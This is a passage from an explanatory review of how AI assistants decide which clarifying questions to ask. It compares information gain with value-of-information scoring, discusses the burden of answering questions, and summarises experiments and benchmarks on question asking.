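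Information gain can also be useful in training because it gives feedback on each question rather than only on the final result. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compared models trained with and without a reward for clarifications that recover the missing fact. Both versions of a 3-billion-parameter model learned to ask questions at about the same rate, but without the reward, the accuracy of answers given after a clarification fell to nearly zero. The effect was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model.

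### Entropy reduction under another name

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) report "value of information" scores in bits. They define the term as an expected reduction in entropy, which is EIG, and note that it equals the decision theorists' measure under the log score. Readers can therefore mistake a paper's results about uncertainty for evidence about decisions, though the units usually show which is meant.

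CruxBench provides some evidence on whether informative questions are also useful in practice. A model receives a forecasting question, such as whether there will be a recession in the United States within two years, and proposes a question about a nearer event that should bear on it. The score is the KL distance between the probabilities implied by a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, before and after the nearer event is settled. Over 293 forecasting questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.016 bits, compared with an average of 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment.

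Dai and colleagues then gave three other models each proposed question with its eventual answer, and had them forecast the original outcome. Their forecasts were generally more accurate when the questions came from a model with a higher score. The correlation was 0.65 on one measure of accuracy and 0.68 on another, though across only eight question-writing models. GPT-5.4 was an exception, because it ranked third in bits but its questions didn't help the forecasters separate the events that happened from those that didn't. Many of its high-scoring questions were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence about the outcome.

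### Scores closer to the decision

There are several compromises between EIG and the full value of information. The simplest keeps EIG but changes the target to what the assistant has to decide. In the menu example, the target becomes the best menu, which depends only on whether the guest has profile D. Its entropy is 0.54 bits at the start and zero once the assistant has excluded D, so the assistant would stop asking at the right point.

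| Question | Value (points) | EIG about the best menu (bits) | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you eat everything? | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Is there a food you dislike? | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Do you dislike pork? | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Do you dislike dairy? | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| Are you allergic to nuts? | 1.75 | 0.54 | 0.125 |

With this target, EIG ranks all five questions in order of their value. CLAIM similarly measures uncertainty over the replies an assistant might give instead of over descriptions of the person. But as the napkin example showed, a target tied to the decision can still mislead if some parts of the decision matter much more than others.

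*Prediction-oriented* gain measures information about the cases the system will later have to predict, averaged over how often they should come up. OPEN, for instance, could measure information about which real articles a person will choose, rather than about the person's weights on ten features. A question about a feature that hardly any articles have would then score close to zero, even if the estimate of the person's weight on it were very uncertain. The designer needs a sample of likely future cases but no utilities.

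One can also replace entropy with a measure of uncertainty based on utility, an idea that goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1962. This measure is how much the assistant expects to lose by acting on its current belief instead of knowing the truth. With the plain menu, it would lose 2 points for seven guests in eight, so its expected loss is 1.75 points. (The guest's profile also has an entropy of 1.75 bits, but this is a coincidence.) The expected drop in this measure equals the value of information, so calculating it requires the same utilities.

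If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the target, the value of a question is its *probability gain*, the expected rise in the probability of the best guess. The dinner assistant's best guess at the start is A, with probability 1/2. After "Do you eat everything?" the best guess will be right 3/4 of the time on average, so the probability gain is 0.25. The table shows that this measure doesn't help in choosing a menu, because it scores a wrong guess about pork the same as one about nuts. It does suit twenty questions, where the questioner only has to name the object.

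Probability gain and EIG can also rank questions differently when the assistant only has to make a simple guess. Suppose the assistant thinks that a guest wants fish with probability 0.7 and meat with probability 0.3. It can ask whether the guest grew up by the sea. Half of those who want fish would say yes, and none of those who want meat would. A yes means the guest wants fish, but fish is still slightly more likely after a no. The assistant orders fish either way, so the probability gain is zero, although the EIG is 0.23 bits. It could instead ask whether the guest wants something light. 75% of those who want fish would say yes, as would 25% of those who want meat. This question has a lower EIG, at 0.16 bits, but a no would change the order to meat, so the probability gain is 0.05.

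Nelson's experiment with gloms and fizos gave mild support to the idea that people follow information gain. In 2010 he and three co-authors published experiments designed to separate the measures more sharply. Participants learned to sort imaginary plankton into two species by seeing many examples, and then chose which of two hidden features to look at before classifying a new one. Probability gain predicted their choices better than information gain did. Participants chose differently when they were given the probabilities as written statistics instead of examples. Sorting plankton rewards correct guesses, so the participants may have learned which question helped with that task. The results therefore don't show that probability gain is the right standard for every question a person asks.

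### Value against information gain in one system

Few experiments compare the two scores inside the same system. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison possible. At each turn, REVOIR decides whether to ask a question or act on the request.

The first test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has a different answer for each version of the film. REVOIR begins by having a language model list five interpretations of the question and rate from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, rescaled to sum to 1, serve as the belief. The model then proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates how a user with each interpretation in mind would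 answer, revises the belief, and writes the reply it would then give. It grades that reply against the interpretations, without access to the correct answer. The average grade, minus a penalty for long messages, is the value of asking that question. If the highest value exceeds the grade for replying at once, REVOIR asks the corresponding question.

To compare this with EIG, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a second version, REIGN. It uses the same prompts, belief and candidate questions, but replaces the grade for the reply with a measure of how concentrated the belief is. They ran both versions on Llama-3.1-8B with seven different word limits, above which a message was penalized. GPT-4o-mini played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

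REVOIR scored 0.004 to 0.028 higher than REIGN in all seven settings. REIGN asked more questions in every setting, so it is fairer to compare settings where the two asked about the same number. The last row shows the most generous setting.

| Questions asked, REVOIR | Correctness | Questions asked, REIGN | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.8 | 0.531 |
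| 5.2 | 0.550 | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| 5.6 | 0.553 | 9.1 | 0.536 |

When both asked the same number of questions, the value-based version scored about 0.01 higher than REIGN. A model that answered without asking anything scored 0.495, and one that saw the correct answer and rephrased it scored 0.619, so the lead is roughly a tenth of the available range. The two versions differed more clearly in when they stopped asking. With the most generous setting, REIGN asked over three more questions than the value-based version and gave slightly worse answers. But REIGN's stopping point also depends on how its designers scaled entropy against the penalty for words, and no scaling is obviously right.

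We would expect a small gap between the two versions on this task because the model is prompted to merge any two interpretations that the same answer would satisfy. The interpretations that remain mostly need different answers, so little of the uncertainty about them is irrelevant to choosing an answer. Plain prompting, with no explicit calculation, also did about as well as either version. With it, Llama-3.1-8B asked 3.8 questions and scored 0.541.

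Nguyen-Hien and colleagues then let the simulated user correct a wrong reply, so the assistant could also learn by answering. REVOIR took this into account and asked fewer questions. Its best score was 0.569, with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. REIGN's best score was slightly higher, at 0.577, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections. Choosing questions by value again mainly saved the user time.

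With some reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly than any of the methods that ask questions. It often covered several interpretations in one reply, such as by listing the actors from four versions of the film. The grading didn't penalise long answers, which helped this strategy, but the value of a question still depends on what else the assistant could do. If a short list would satisfy the user, asking which version they mean may gain 2 bits of information without being useful.

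The second test, ADAPT, simulates a kitchen with over 230 objects. The assistant has to prepare breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR finds the value of a question by simulating answers to it. For each answer, it plans the whole task, predicts the final state of the kitchen and estimates the share of preferences that state would satisfy. The results in the table all use Llama-3.1-70B and are for people whose preferences the systems had not seen.

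| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |

REVOIR did nearly as well with two questions as a model that asked 22, and better when its prompt included other people's preferences as examples. But the calculation of value can't explain all of this. REVOIR did slightly worse than ordinary prompting when it assigned probabilities to whole preference profiles. It improved by more than 16 percentage points when it kept a separate probability for each preference instead, with the same rule for deciding whether to ask. The examples helped too, probably because they showed what people in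 this test tend to want.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' direct evidence for preferring value to EIG comes from one task with simulated users. In a small check of the simulation, human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether a reply was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, and with the grading in 41 of the 57 pairs of answers where they had a preference. The team didn't run REIGN on ADAPT, which would have been the more telling comparison. A person can have many preferences that don't affect the meal in question, so EIG has more chances to go wrong there than on ambiguous questions whose interpretations all need different answers.

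### An agent that can't use the answer

The textbook definition of a question's value assumes an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore an answer, so the answer's expected value is never negative. A language model, however, may misread the answer or forget it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind MT-InfoSeek) therefore measures a question's value to the agent that asks it.

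One example is an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal more about them than asking whether they have a deadline, but only the answer about the deadline can affect the choice. Even the deadline question is useless if the agent ignores the answer.

To measure this, they run the agent repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs it has to ask a given question first, and in others it carries on as it likes and may ask its own questions. The value of adding the question is the difference in average outcome, which can be negative. A second, smaller model learns to predict these differences and decides when to step in with a question.

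A question's value can change as the agent improves. Training might teach the agent to make better use of the deadline, which would make the question more valuable, or to ask about deadlines unprompted, which would make the extra question redundant. Huang and colleagues therefore train both models together and keep measuring the questions' value. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, their method had the highest average score in all ten test settings and beat the next best method by 13.2 percentage points on a travel-planning task. Freezing the second model's estimates while the agent kept learning lowered the average score in all six settings where they tried it.

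## What a question costs the person who answers it

The nut question was worth 1.75 points in the dinner example, but that figure left out the question's *burden* on the guest, who has to stop what they are doing, read the question, think of the answer, type it and tell a stranger something about their health. If the burden outweighs the question's value, the assistant shouldn't ask it, however much it would learn.

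### Measuring burden

The number of questions is the easiest part of burden to measure, and evaluations that consider burden usually stop there. But a count treats a one-word confirmation like a request to dig out last year's receipts. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, therefore charge one unit for each question and add two surcharges:

cost of a conversation = sum over questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

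A language model sets two penalties for each question, reading effort and avoidability, both from 0 to 1. Reading effort is higher if a question is long, full of jargon or really several questions in one. Avoidability is low only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. Asking a shopper for an unstated size therefore gets a low avoidability penalty, while asking for a price printed on the product page gets a high one. The model agreed with human annotators on 90% of comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

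Researchers can also measure this burden from users' behavior. In *MINT*, Freyberg, Guha Roy and colleagues (2024) used the share of users who gave up at each screen of a real dermatology app as that screen's burden. The app asked for three photographs and the answers to 25 questions, spread over six screens. Their system asks only for the items that should change the diagnosis most, and stops when no item would change it enough. In one version, the median number of questions fell from 25 to 8, and the share of cases with the correct condition among the model's top three guesses fell from 63.1% to 61.2%.

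An estimated 3.1% of users would give up under this system, compared with 4.6% when the app asked for everything. This improvement was simulated from the app's figures, not observed. The simulation assumes that leaving at one screen is independent of leaving at another and that the order of the questions doesn't matter.

Freyberg and colleagues also estimate that more people would see a correct result with the shorter form, because fewer would leave before finishing. Their averages don't obviously support this, since multiplying accuracy by the share of users who finish gives 60.2% for the full form and 59.3% for the shorter one. The estimate could still be right if the version they simulated was more accurate than the one above.

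Drop-off can reflect anything that drives people away, including embarrassment, but it doesn't separate the reasons, and it misses people who finish the form in a bad mood. Ratings can capture some of what drop-off misses. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had people rate the difficulty or effort of answering on a seven-point scale.

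None of these studies measured recall, typing or disclosure separately, and they contain little about interruption. Zhang and colleagues call their limit on questions an "interruption budget", but a question counts the same toward that limit whether the person is waiting for it or busy with something else.

### Hard questions have noisy answers

EIG already accounts for one kind of burden, the difficulty of the question. A person who finds a question hard will often answer it wrongly or almost at random, and the subtracted term in the answer-side formula lowers that question's score.

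Bıyık and colleagues made this argument for robots that learn how someone wants them to move. The robot shows two movements, the person picks one, and the robot revises its belief about the weights the person gives to features such as speed or distance from obstacles. A popular way to choose the pair at the time was *volume removal*, which picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most probability. For a question with a fixed set of answers, the score comes to

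volume removal = 1 − sum over answers of P(answer)²

This score is highest when all answers are equally likely, whatever the reason. A question that offers two identical movements scores 1/2, because the person can only pick at random. A question that perfectly separates two equally likely kinds of person also scores 1/2, the maximum for a question with two options. The score therefore can't distinguish a useless question from an ideal one, and choosing questions by predictive entropy has the same flaw. EIG is 0 bits for the identical pair and 1 bit for the ideal question.

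Questions with nearly identical options are also hard to answer. Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half the range if people could answer perfectly, but hardly anyone can see the difference.

In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, two equally likely personas favoured opposite options by 2, which gave the comparison an EIG of 0.47 bits. If they favoured their options by only 0.2, each persona would pick its own favourite 55% of the time and the EIG would fall to 0.007 bits.

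Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain and volume removal on people, 15 with simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each question. They rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal also produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants preferred the movement the robot had learned from information gain.

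The groups were small, but the ratings fit the theory. They show that EIG avoids one kind of bad question that volume removal can't detect, but not that it finds questions people would call easier than other sensible ones. The result also depends on an answer model that accurately represents which differences people can perceive.

### Reliable answers can still be costly

A guest asked whether they have a bowel disease may know immediately and answer correctly, but resent the question. Their answer is as reliable as one about whether they like pork, so EIG does not distinguish between the two questions.

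Requiring more effort from the person can raise a question's expected information gain. Someone who guesses last month's grocery bill will often be wrong, so an assistant that insists on the exact figure gets a more informative answer by making the person check their bank statement.

Refusals also show the limits of the score. If one guest in five declines to answer the nut question, regardless of their profile, its EIG falls by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43 bits. The lower score accounts for the missing answers, but not for the discomfort of guests who reply anyway. And if guests with allergies are more likely to refuse than others, the assistant learns something from a refusal that the guest wanted to keep private.

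### Subtracting a price, dividing by effort or setting a limit

A designer who wants the score to reflect the burden of answering has to add it. Suppose the dinner assistant can ask either "Do you eat everything?", which takes the guest 4 seconds to answer, or "Which do you avoid: pork, dairy, nuts or nothing?", which takes 10. (The times are invented.) The second question fully determines the guest's profile, so its expected information gain is the full 1.75 bits.

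| Question | EIG (bits) | Time (seconds) | EIG minus 0.05 bits a second | EIG minus 0.15 bits a second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you eat everything? | 1.00 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Which do you avoid? | 1.75 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Subtracting a penalty for each second of the guest's time from the information gain favours the second question if the penalty is below 0.125 bits a second, and the first if it is above. Dividing the gain by effort favours the first question and doesn't require choosing a penalty. Allowing only one question favours the second, but a time limit of 8 seconds rules it out.

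Splitting the question works well here, because asking about A, B and C in turn takes 1.75 questions on average, or 7 seconds, and provides the same information that the longer question provides in 10. But if every message also interrupts the guest, adding another 5 seconds, the short questions take 15.75 seconds on average and the long one takes 15. The long question then provides more information per second, 0.117 bits compared with 0.111. A designer who leaves out interruptions will therefore tend to split questions into too many small ones.

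A ratio also doesn't determine when the assistant should stop. Some question will always have the highest ratio, and even a trivial question can have a high one if it takes almost no time to answer. A limit on the number of questions settles when to stop, but it is the same for ordering a sandwich as for planning a wedding. Subtracting the person's effort from the assistant's gain adapts to the stakes, but both must be in the same unit, and it isn't obvious how many bits a second is worth. Effort is easier to compare with an improvement in the outcome, so subtraction makes more sense when the score is the value of information.

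### When subtraction says to stop

Subtracting a penalty for the burden each question puts on the person gives a simple stopping rule, which is to stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that this rule is optimal for EIG when each answer depends only on the person's weights, so that earlier answers can't make later questions more informative on average. However, their proof compares stopping with asking a series of questions fixed in advance, so an assistant that can decide after each answer whether to continue may do better.

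For the guest whose friend said they eat anything, the assistant is 90% sure of profile A. The entropy is 0.63 bits, and the best question, "Do you eat everything?", has an EIG of 0.47 bits. If each question costs 0.48 bits, an assistant following the rule stops without asking it. But if the assistant asked it and continued only after a no, it would ask 1.17 questions on average, which would cost 0.56 bits and remove all 0.63 bits of entropy.

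Dong and colleagues apply the same kind of rule to the value of information. Their method subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's estimated value, then asks the best question if its net value is above zero and otherwise commits to an action. Because it considers only the next question, it can also stop too soon.

The researchers tried it on four tasks. Two were the animal and disease tasks, with correct answers worth 1 and 10 respectively. In the third, the model saw which flights a person chose in five rounds and had to predict which of three new flights that person would want. The fourth was set in an online shop, and the researchers removed details from the requests, so "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

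One hand-tuned alternative was to ask a fixed number of questions, and another was to keep asking until the model reported enough confidence in its answer. On flights, GPT-4.1 did as well with an average of 1.5 questions under the new rule as when it always asked four.

In one diagnosis, the model stopped at 90% confidence after nine questions and named the wrong disease. Under the value-based rule, it asked several more questions and got the diagnosis right. In an animal game, the same rule stopped the model after about eight questions, at just 55% confidence, because the value of another question only equaled the 0.05 penalty for asking it.

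Dong and colleagues assumed costs from 0.01 to 0.20 per question and did not measure them on people. The table gives the combined scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash on animals and diseases after subtracting these costs.

| Price per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
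| 0.05 | Always ask five | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule lost in the last two rows, and at the highest penalty per question it did worse than asking nothing. Asking nothing is always an option under the rule, so this couldn't happen on average if the model's estimates were right. The model must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

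Dong and colleagues say the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they don't list which 18. Their tables contain at least one more loss. With GPT-4.1 at a price of 0.01, the value-based rule scored 14.14, while always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40.

GPT-4.1 also hardly responded to the penalty for each question. When the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05, its average number of questions about an animal fell only from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini's fell from 8.5 to 4.2. A stopping rule can respond sensibly to a penalty only if the estimated values are roughly right, and for GPT-4.1 they may have been too large for these penalties to matter.

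### Which conversations people find tiring

Zhang and colleagues tested their measure of burden against human judgement. Two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations between an assistant and a simulated customer, without knowing which method or model had produced them. For each pair, they chose which conversation had the more burdensome questions and which would be more tiring overall.

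In half the pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. Annotators judged the questions in that conversation more burdensome in 90.8% of answers, leaving out ties, but they found the conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5% of answers.

In the other 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions and were about equally long, but their calculated costs differed by at least half a unit. The annotators found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring in 75.0% of answers. Avoidability alone predicted 73.6% of these answers, while the number of words in the questions predicted 56.7%, close to chance, so people apparently mind avoidable questions more than long ones.

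This is the best evidence here that burden depends on more than the number of questions, though it comes from two people who read the conversations and answered none of the questions themselves. It also covers customer service, where pointless questions are easy to recognise. The formula would assign a low burden to an intrusive question that the task requires.

They then measured how much worse an assistant performs when it asks fewer questions. Eight models handled requests about shopping, flights and phone service from simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. The table compares the results with a strict limit on questions and with no limit. Rewards are task scores out of 100.

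| Limit | Burden saved | Reward lost (points) | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |

Telling the models in the prompt to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. A strict limit worked much better. The models also differed in how much they gained from each question. In the phone service tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

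Another version of the assistant asked a question only if its estimated information gain about the customer's needs exceeded a threshold. Zhang and colleagues adapted this rule from Dong and colleagues and call it a value-of-information gate, although it estimates information gain, not how much the answer would improve the outcome. The rule did not reduce the burden on customers. In a follow-up with three GPT models under the same limit on questions, the version with the rule scored 4.6 points lower than the version with only the limit, at equal cost, and its questions were more avoidable. A customer's answer can be informative to the model even if the model could have found the same fact in a database.

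Checking each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier answers saved another 13% of the burden with little loss of reward. Without the record, the same kind of check lowered the reward for the same burden.

A low burden can also mean that an assistant asked too few questions, as the models that stopped early in guessing games did. In the shopping tasks, the customer's request left out an average of 7.1 requirements. Even with no limit on questions, the models found only 31% of these missing requirements.

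### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions take effort to answer but provide no information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing some of the information from 500 real software bug reports and having models ask for what was missing. A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. "Which Python version?" is usually answerable, but "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's inner workings, which the person who reported the bug may never have seen.

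By this standard, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. The share fell as models asked more questions, and the success of the coding model that received the answers levelled off.

EIG would be zero for an unanswerable question if the answer model predicted "I don't know" under every hypothesis. But a language model that predicts answers by assuming each hypothesis in turn can usually generate a plausible middleware order for each one, which makes the question look very informative. A designer can reduce this error by including "I don't know" among the possible answers and checking how often people give it.

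Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead trained a small model to ask answerable questions about the kinds of information that most often affected success. The table shows the results when the same coding model then tried to fix 250 of the bugs.

| Who asks | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
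| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

The trained model matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Its questions weren't more answerable than GPT-5's, so it got about 1.1 answers per report, while GPT-5 got about 1.9. It seems to have matched GPT-5 with fewer answers because it asked more often about the error itself, for example by requesting a screenshot of the faulty output. Such questions were 26% of its total, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

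In this experiment, a simulated user with access to the full report answered in place of bug reporters, and GPT-5 judged whether each question was answerable. A real reporter may know things they never wrote down, or may have forgotten what they did write. The 37% is therefore a rough estimate of how often real people could reply, and it doesn't measure the effort of replying.

### How being asked changes what people do next

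For an experiment, Zheng and colleagues recruited 180 people online and gave each of them three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. The assistant first asked half of them two questions, each with two options to choose from. It replied to the others immediately.

The researchers prepared the questions and replies in advance, using text that language models had generated. People who were asked questions got replies that followed the preferences they had chosen, while people who weren't asked any got replies that followed preferences picked at random. In both groups, two of each person's three replies also broke one of the stated requirements, for instance by planning to install a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

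| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Usefulness of the reply (out of 7) | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Time spent reading the reply (seconds) | 81 | 55 |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people feel better understood, but the difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Still, people who had answered them asked for changes based on their own tastes less often (11% of replies compared with 19%), so the questions probably saved some people a second request.

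The people who answered the questions didn't find them much trouble, rating the extra effort 2.8 out of 7 on average. But there were only two questions, and each needed a single choice, which is about as little effort as a question can take. Open-ended or personal questions could have been less welcome.

A more worrying result is that people who had answered questions checked the reply less and accepted more faulty ones. They accepted 60% of faults in parts of the plan they had been asked about, compared with 43% of faults elsewhere. The fault never concerned the preference they had stated, but a reply that respected their preference may have made that part of the plan seem settled. They may also have overlooked the fault because they liked a plan that suited them, since the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better-fitting reply.

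None of the estimates above include this effect. Shorter reading time helps the person if the reply is correct but harms them if it is wrong. An assistant that asks about one aspect of a plan could partly offset that harm by rechecking the stated requirements for that aspect before it replies.

### Who sets the price

In every system described here, the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question or the limit on questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the right choice varies from person to person, and they report the reward and the burden separately so that readers can decide how to weigh them.

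Their averages show roughly how much the rate matters. One unit is the burden of answering a clear and necessary question, and a typical question imposes about one and a half units. The first question added nearly 6 points of reward per unit of burden, the second about 3.5, and later ones a little under 2. So someone who would give up 4 points to avoid a unit of burden is best served by one question, and someone who would give up 2.5 points is best served by two. At 1 point, there is no need for a limit. A person in a hurry who would give up 7 points is better off if the assistant just guesses.

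The best limit also depended on the model, so a limit set for one model may need to change for another. With the rate fixed at 3 points, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

Few people could say in reward points how burdensome a question is. It is more realistic to let them choose a maximum number of questions, or decline a question and have the assistant continue without the answer, which Dong and colleagues recommend. An assistant could also learn this from behaviour and ask less after someone skips a question or replies with one word. But someone may skip a question because it is intrusive or because they don't know the answer, and only the first reason suggests that the assistant should avoid the subject.

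A company that runs an assistant can measure how many people quit at a question more easily than how uncomfortable it makes them, so it may underestimate the burden on people who have no choice but to finish. A patient who needs a diagnosis will answer an embarrassing question that would make a casual user quit. If the company looked only at who quit, the question would seem to be less of a burden for the patient than for the casual user.

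The burden of disclosing information is the hardest to measure, because it can continue after the conversation ends. A guest who tells a restaurant about an allergy spends the same few seconds whether the restaurant forgets it after dinner or sells it to an insurer. A measure based on time or reading effort would be the same in both cases. To judge the burden fairly, the guest would have to know what will happen to the answer.
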